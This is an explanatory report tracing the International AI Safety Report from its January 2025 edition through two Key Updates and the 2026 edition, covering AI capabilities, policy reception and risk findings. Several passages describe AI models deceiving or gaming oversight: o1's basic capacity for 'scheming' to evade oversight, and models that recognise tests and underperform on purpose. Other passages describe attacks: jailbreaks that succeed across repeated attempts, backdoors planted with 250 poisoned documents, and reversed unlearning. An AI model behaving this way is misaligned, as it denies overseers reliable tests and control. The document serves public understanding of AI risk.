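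The report lists ten relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion, hacking and the development of other AI systems. OpenAI tested o1 for all ten or commissioned others to do so. One outside organisation found that o1 had become much better at inferring what others believe and had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means pursuing goals by evading human oversight.

The International AI Safety Report nevertheless judged that there had been only "modest" advancement towards the abilities that could threaten human control. Existing systems had rudimentary versions of these abilities, which would have to become far stronger to pose that threat. Researchers did not know which combination of abilities would be enough, and they lacked accepted tests for many of them. The same model could therefore be a significant advance in hacking but a modest one towards loss of control,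 even though hacking is one of the listed abilities.

Evidence on whether AI systems would use such abilities was weaker still. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simple AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin had always appeared in the same place during training, so the system learned to go to that place and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. A more capable system could in theory learn a similarly wrong lesson and behave well only while people were watching, but there was little evidence of how likely this was. Some mathematical models suggest that most goals give a capable system a reason to escape oversight, since an overseer might interfere. But some of these models treat every possible lesson from training as equally likely, which is unrealistic because developers influence what a system learns.

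Experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control still ranged from implausible to likely. Only the description of the middle position changed, from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". Neither phrase came with a number, so it is hard to tell how far opinion had moved. The January report could not rule out that AI would gain the abilities needed for loss of control within several years if general progress was extremely rapid, but considered this unlikely if progress was slower.

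### The Chair's update on o3 and R1

In his opening note to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio wrote that o3, the successor to o1, performed significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. It beat many, but not all, human experts on some of these tests. On one abstract reasoning test, it achieved a result that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

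Bengio took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He also thought they suggested that inference scaling could overcome some of the earlier limits of AI. The high cost of inference might have slowed progress, but he pointed to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were succeeding in lowering that cost. He asked readers of the risk assessments to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them.

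Bengio still had little evidence, only early results that OpenAI had announced for o3, a model it had not yet released. o3 had also benefited from better scaffolding and more compute per problem, and there was no public information on how well it handled open-ended work outside tests. Bengio therefore wrote that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks, and he presented o3 as another example of the evidence dilemma.

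The note did not change the rest of the text. The range of possible progress in the key findings was still slow to extremely rapid, although Bengio's reading of o3 made the slow end look less likely. The judgements on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control also stayed the same. Bengio named all three among the risks for which o3 could matter, but only the chapters on hacking and biological weapons have a dagger beside their key information to direct readers to his note. The chapter on loss of control describes "modest" advancement and does not mention o3.

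## The Paris summit, the Key Updates and the second edition

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after the January report came out. France had changed the summits' name and emphasis. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits had focused on safety, while President Emmanuel Macron wanted this one to spread optimism about AI and attract investment.

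### Reception in Paris

The UK government's press release for the launch, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, promoted the report as a "global handbook on AI safety". In it, the French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, called for the work to continue in the long term. But Transformer's *Leaked* reported that the head of the summit, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction" for which there was no evidence.

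Bengio presented the report mainly at side events. The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) dates one presentation, at the ENS university in Paris, to Thursday 6 February. A longer version of the same story in Hürriyet Daily News quotes Bengio's fear that "humanity could disappear within 10 years" and his call for heavier regulation. The report endorses neither, but a listener could easily have mistaken the Chair's opinions for its findings. Bengio spoke again on the second day of the summit, at a conference on AI testing that Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, organised with Microsoft and other partners.

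Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, shared a panel with Bengio before the summit. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reported that she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, but she also wrote in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that the report had received much attention in China. The two disagreed about open models. Bengio worried about misuse, while Fu thought that openness helps people find and repair flaws sooner. Bengio conceded that openness made problems easier to identify, and the January report's chapter on open-weight models contains both arguments.

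The summit declaration apparently did not use the report. A draft dated 30 January, which Transformer printed in full, praises the two earlier summits and supports a new scientific panel at the United Nations, but does not mention Bengio's report. The text probably changed little after that. When the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to national delegations on 7 February, the cover note listed only a small change to the title. CSIS wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This slightly exaggerates, since the draft has a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", but the only risk it promises to address there is to "information integrity".

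Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the UK did not. The British government complained that the text lacked clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

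These complaints were about the summit, and most came from people who wanted it to take the report's subject more seriously. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, credited the summit series with using the report to strengthen the science of AI risk. ITU's *AI Action Summit report* called Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach to safety.

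In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology criticised the report's content from the perspective of system safety, an engineering discipline that looks for hazards in a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. On this view, examining a model alone cannot establish that it is safe. The January report had found that the best technical methods still had "highly significant limitations" and offered no guarantees of the kind that other safety-critical fields provide. Dobbe replied that this was unsurprising, because such methods leave out the setting in which people use the model. He also objected that the report did not explain how its writers chose their list of risks.

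The first objection applies as much to the governments as to the writers, since the governments had commissioned a review of technical methods. The second is harder to answer, because the choice of risks was up to Bengio. Dobbe later commented on the 2026 report as an informal reviewer, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with him on hazard analysis, became one of its core writers.

### Why one report a year was too slow

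Bengio had to add his note on o3 before the January report was even published. In October 2025 he and two new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they would no longer wait a year between publications. In January, they wrote, reasoning models had been a recent development with uncertain implications. Nine months later millions of people used them every day. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had risen from about 75% to 85%, and the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, from about 10% to 25%. They added that people get used to new abilities so quickly that they find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving.

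They responded with Key Updates, short reports that each covered one area where the evidence had changed. The Expert Advisory Panel also gave technical feedback on these updates. Without the Key Updates, policymakers would have relied until February 2026 on a report that covered evidence only up to 5 December 2024.

### The first Key Update: abilities and their risks

The UK government published the first Key Update on 15 October 2025. The January report had described leading companies as betting on scaling, but the Key Update attributed many of the year's biggest gains to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and to using more compute on each problem. Larger training runs still mattered, since the four largest on record were all for models published in 2025.

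In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering problems, the best score rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60% in mid-2025. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) added that the best systems had passed 70% by the day of publication, after the writers had finished the text.

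The size of the rise depends on the starting point. The January report gave 45% for August 2024, higher than the Key Update's figure for several months later. The two figures probably come from different test setups, since scaffolding affects the score. Memorisation may also have raised the scores. One study found that models' answers shared up to 35% of their text with the SWE-bench problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. On a test designed to prevent memorisation, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools.

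Results from ordinary work were weaker still:

- In simulated customer service, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks.
- In a simulated software firm, they completed 30% of 175 tasks.
- In workplace experiments at large companies, developers with AI assistance finished 26% more tasks.
- In a study of 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well, AI tools made the work take 19% longer.

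January's warning that test scores overstate practical usefulness therefore survived the update.

The second revision concerned biological weapons. The January report had found more evidence of risk but an unclear effect in the real world. By October one study had shown that a language model could solve problems with virology laboratory procedures better than 94% of the experts tested. Three companies had also added safeguards to new models:

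- Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protection against theft of the model and tighter limits on weapons-related use. It could not show that the model had crossed the threshold for these measures, but it could not rule this out either.
- OpenAI took similar steps with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, because it could not exclude the possibility that they would help novices make biological weapons.
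- Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after deciding that the model's technical knowledge was an early warning sign.

The evidence that AI would help a real attacker was still contested, but companies' response to it had changed more. The January report's example of an advance commitment was a promise to add defences once a model could significantly help people make weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI now added defences because tests had not ruled out that their models could give such help. This reverses the burden of proof and resolves the evidence dilemma in favour of caution, but only for companies that choose to follow the same rule.

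The assessment of hacking became more serious after the January report, which had judged the risk to be growing but limited. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, AI found 77% and repaired 61% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. AI companies reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models to analyse known flaws and write code for hacking tools. AI still had significant trouble carrying out a full attack without human guidance, and it remained unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

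The fourth revision concerned loss of control. In January there had been little evidence of whether AI systems would use the abilities needed to escape oversight. The first Key Update reported a small number of experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, in some cases by underperforming. If a model does this, a good test result no longer shows how it will behave with ordinary users. The written reasoning of newer models might help overseers notice this, but other studies found that it does not always match how the model reached its answer. The press release went further than the text and described models as "increasingly likely" to show this awareness. The Key Update stressed that the evidence came mainly from laboratories and that its implications for everyday use were very uncertain.

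### The second Key Update: safeguards and risk management

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 25 November, covered the methods that Dobbe had criticised. The January report had concluded that no technique could reliably prevent even "overtly unsafe outputs". The update reported progress, but it was limited. Attackers who used specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, although that rate had been falling slightly.

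That figure allows a rough estimate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.5

and p is about 0.067. A model could therefore block 93% of individual attempts and still fail half of the people who keep trying. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure, but the calculation shows why a low failure rate offers little protection against someone persistent. The data came from the developers' own reports on one kind of attack. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dropped this detail and applied the figure to safeguards in general.

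Developers increasingly responded with defence-in-depth, using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then filter its answers and monitor its use. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks, and their failures were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get through. Bengio and colleagues cited research showing that attackers can design an attack to break each layer in turn, so the real protection is weaker than this.

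Other findings suggested that attacks were becoming easy compared with defences. An attacker could plant a hidden weakness in a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data, and larger models did not require more. Watermarks, patterns that identify AI-generated text or images, had improved, but people could still remove or forge them with fairly simple edits.

The update also revised the assessment of open-weight models. The best of them now trailed the best closed models by less than a year, and the gap had narrowed. Developers had tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but others could reverse this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data looked more promising. If an open-weight model matches the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a year and anyone can strip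 out its safeguards, those companies' precautions delay the risk but do not remove it.

The doubts about risk management in the January report changed least. At least 12 companies now had a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document describing how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they become dangerous. The number had more than doubled in 2025, but the frameworks were largely voluntary and had no clear method for deciding how much risk was acceptable. Several companies also mentioned safety cases, but an OECD analysis of 20 organisations found that few checked systematically whether their documented controls worked in practice.

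The second Key Update also briefly described government schemes, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and South Korea's Basic Act on AI. Most of the schemes were too new for anyone to know whether they worked. The update partly met Ciarán Seoighe's request for an account of regulatory approaches, and it showed that writers could describe such rules without recommending any.

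### The 2026 report and its narrower scope

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeated the main findings of both Key Updates and stated some of them more firmly. The evidence that models recognise tests had been preliminary in October, but in February they wrote that this behaviour had become more common and had made reliable testing before release harder. They still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

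The most visible change was the narrower scope. After consulting widely, Bengio limited the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. He explained that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN's new scientific panel would cover broader concerns.

| Class of risk | Kept from January 2025 | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, hacking, biological and chemical weapons | None | None |
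| Malfunctions | Unreliable products, loss of control | Bias | None |
| Systemic risks | Jobs | Global AI R&D divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Human autonomy |

This reversed part of the previous revision, which had expanded the coverage of the environment and the global AI divide. A year later, neither subject had its own chapter. The new scope is also loosely defined. It includes fake sexual images as an emerging risk, although people have made them for years with freely available image generators that are far from the frontier, but excludes AI's energy use, to which the largest models contribute.

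The new chapter on human autonomy considers whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking and whether AI companions make some users lonelier. Another new chapter covers societal resilience, the ability to absorb harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and brings the report somewhat closer to Dobbe's wider view of safety. The writers also added forecasts and four OECD scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to faster progress. The scenarios are more specific than the January report's range from slow to extremely rapid progress, but disagreement about the pace is as wide as before.

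This edition received comments from 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, up from 19 and 14 in January 2025. The companies included OpenAI, which was not on the earlier list.

The United States was not among the countries that nominated panel members. The UK government had named it among the report's backers in January 2025, when 30 countries took part. The abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the number as 29, and the report's list omits the United States without explanation. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only if the EU, the OECD and the UN are counted. Both Key Updates still gave the number of countries as 30, so the United States may have left between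 November and February, unless the writers repeated the old number.

The loss was more political than scientific. Researchers at American universities, including Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, stayed on as writers, but the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based no longer had an official nominee.

No further Key Update seems to have appeared in 2026. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the November text as the second of two.

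The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel that Bengio co-chairs, published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* restates the evidence dilemma almost exactly and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It covers the environment, human rights and culture as well as security, including some subjects that the 2026 report dropped. The Paris declaration had supported creating this panel but passed over Bengio's own report, so his central argument reached governments through the UN.

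### Multi-day projects in late 2026

The January report found that most experts thought AI could not yet carry out a programming or research project lasting several days. When asked at the Indian summit in February 2026 what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work on their own for extended periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

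Researchers measure this with the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In the study that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cited, the horizon for software and related research tasks grew from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to just over two hours in August. It tripled in seven months, which means that it doubled about every 4.4 months. At that pace it would have reached

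2 hours × 2<sup>15/4.4</sup> ≈ 21 hours

by November 2026, 15 months later. That is more than two and a half working days. The result is a projection, and it allows for failure half the time. The 2026 report gave a much shorter figure, about half an hour, for tasks that agents could complete reliably.

Reports from late 2026 suggest that progress did not slow. AI Forecast Ledger's news digest *The Wire* (2026) summarised an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, likely because it used AI extensively in its research.

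The same digest reported that an upcoming OpenAI model had, on its own, searched the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It found 948 flaws that could give a user privileges they should not have, and it wrote repairs for a human researcher to review. Even at one flaw an hour, a person would need about 118 working days to do the same work. But the work divides into many separate searches, so it is a weaker test of whether a model can follow a single plan for days.

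The January report's judgement is therefore out of date for large software projects with clear goals and checkable results. But METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, and a search for software flaws has a clear goal from the start. Neither shows whether the judgement still holds for its other subject, research projects in which the researcher must also work out which question to ask.
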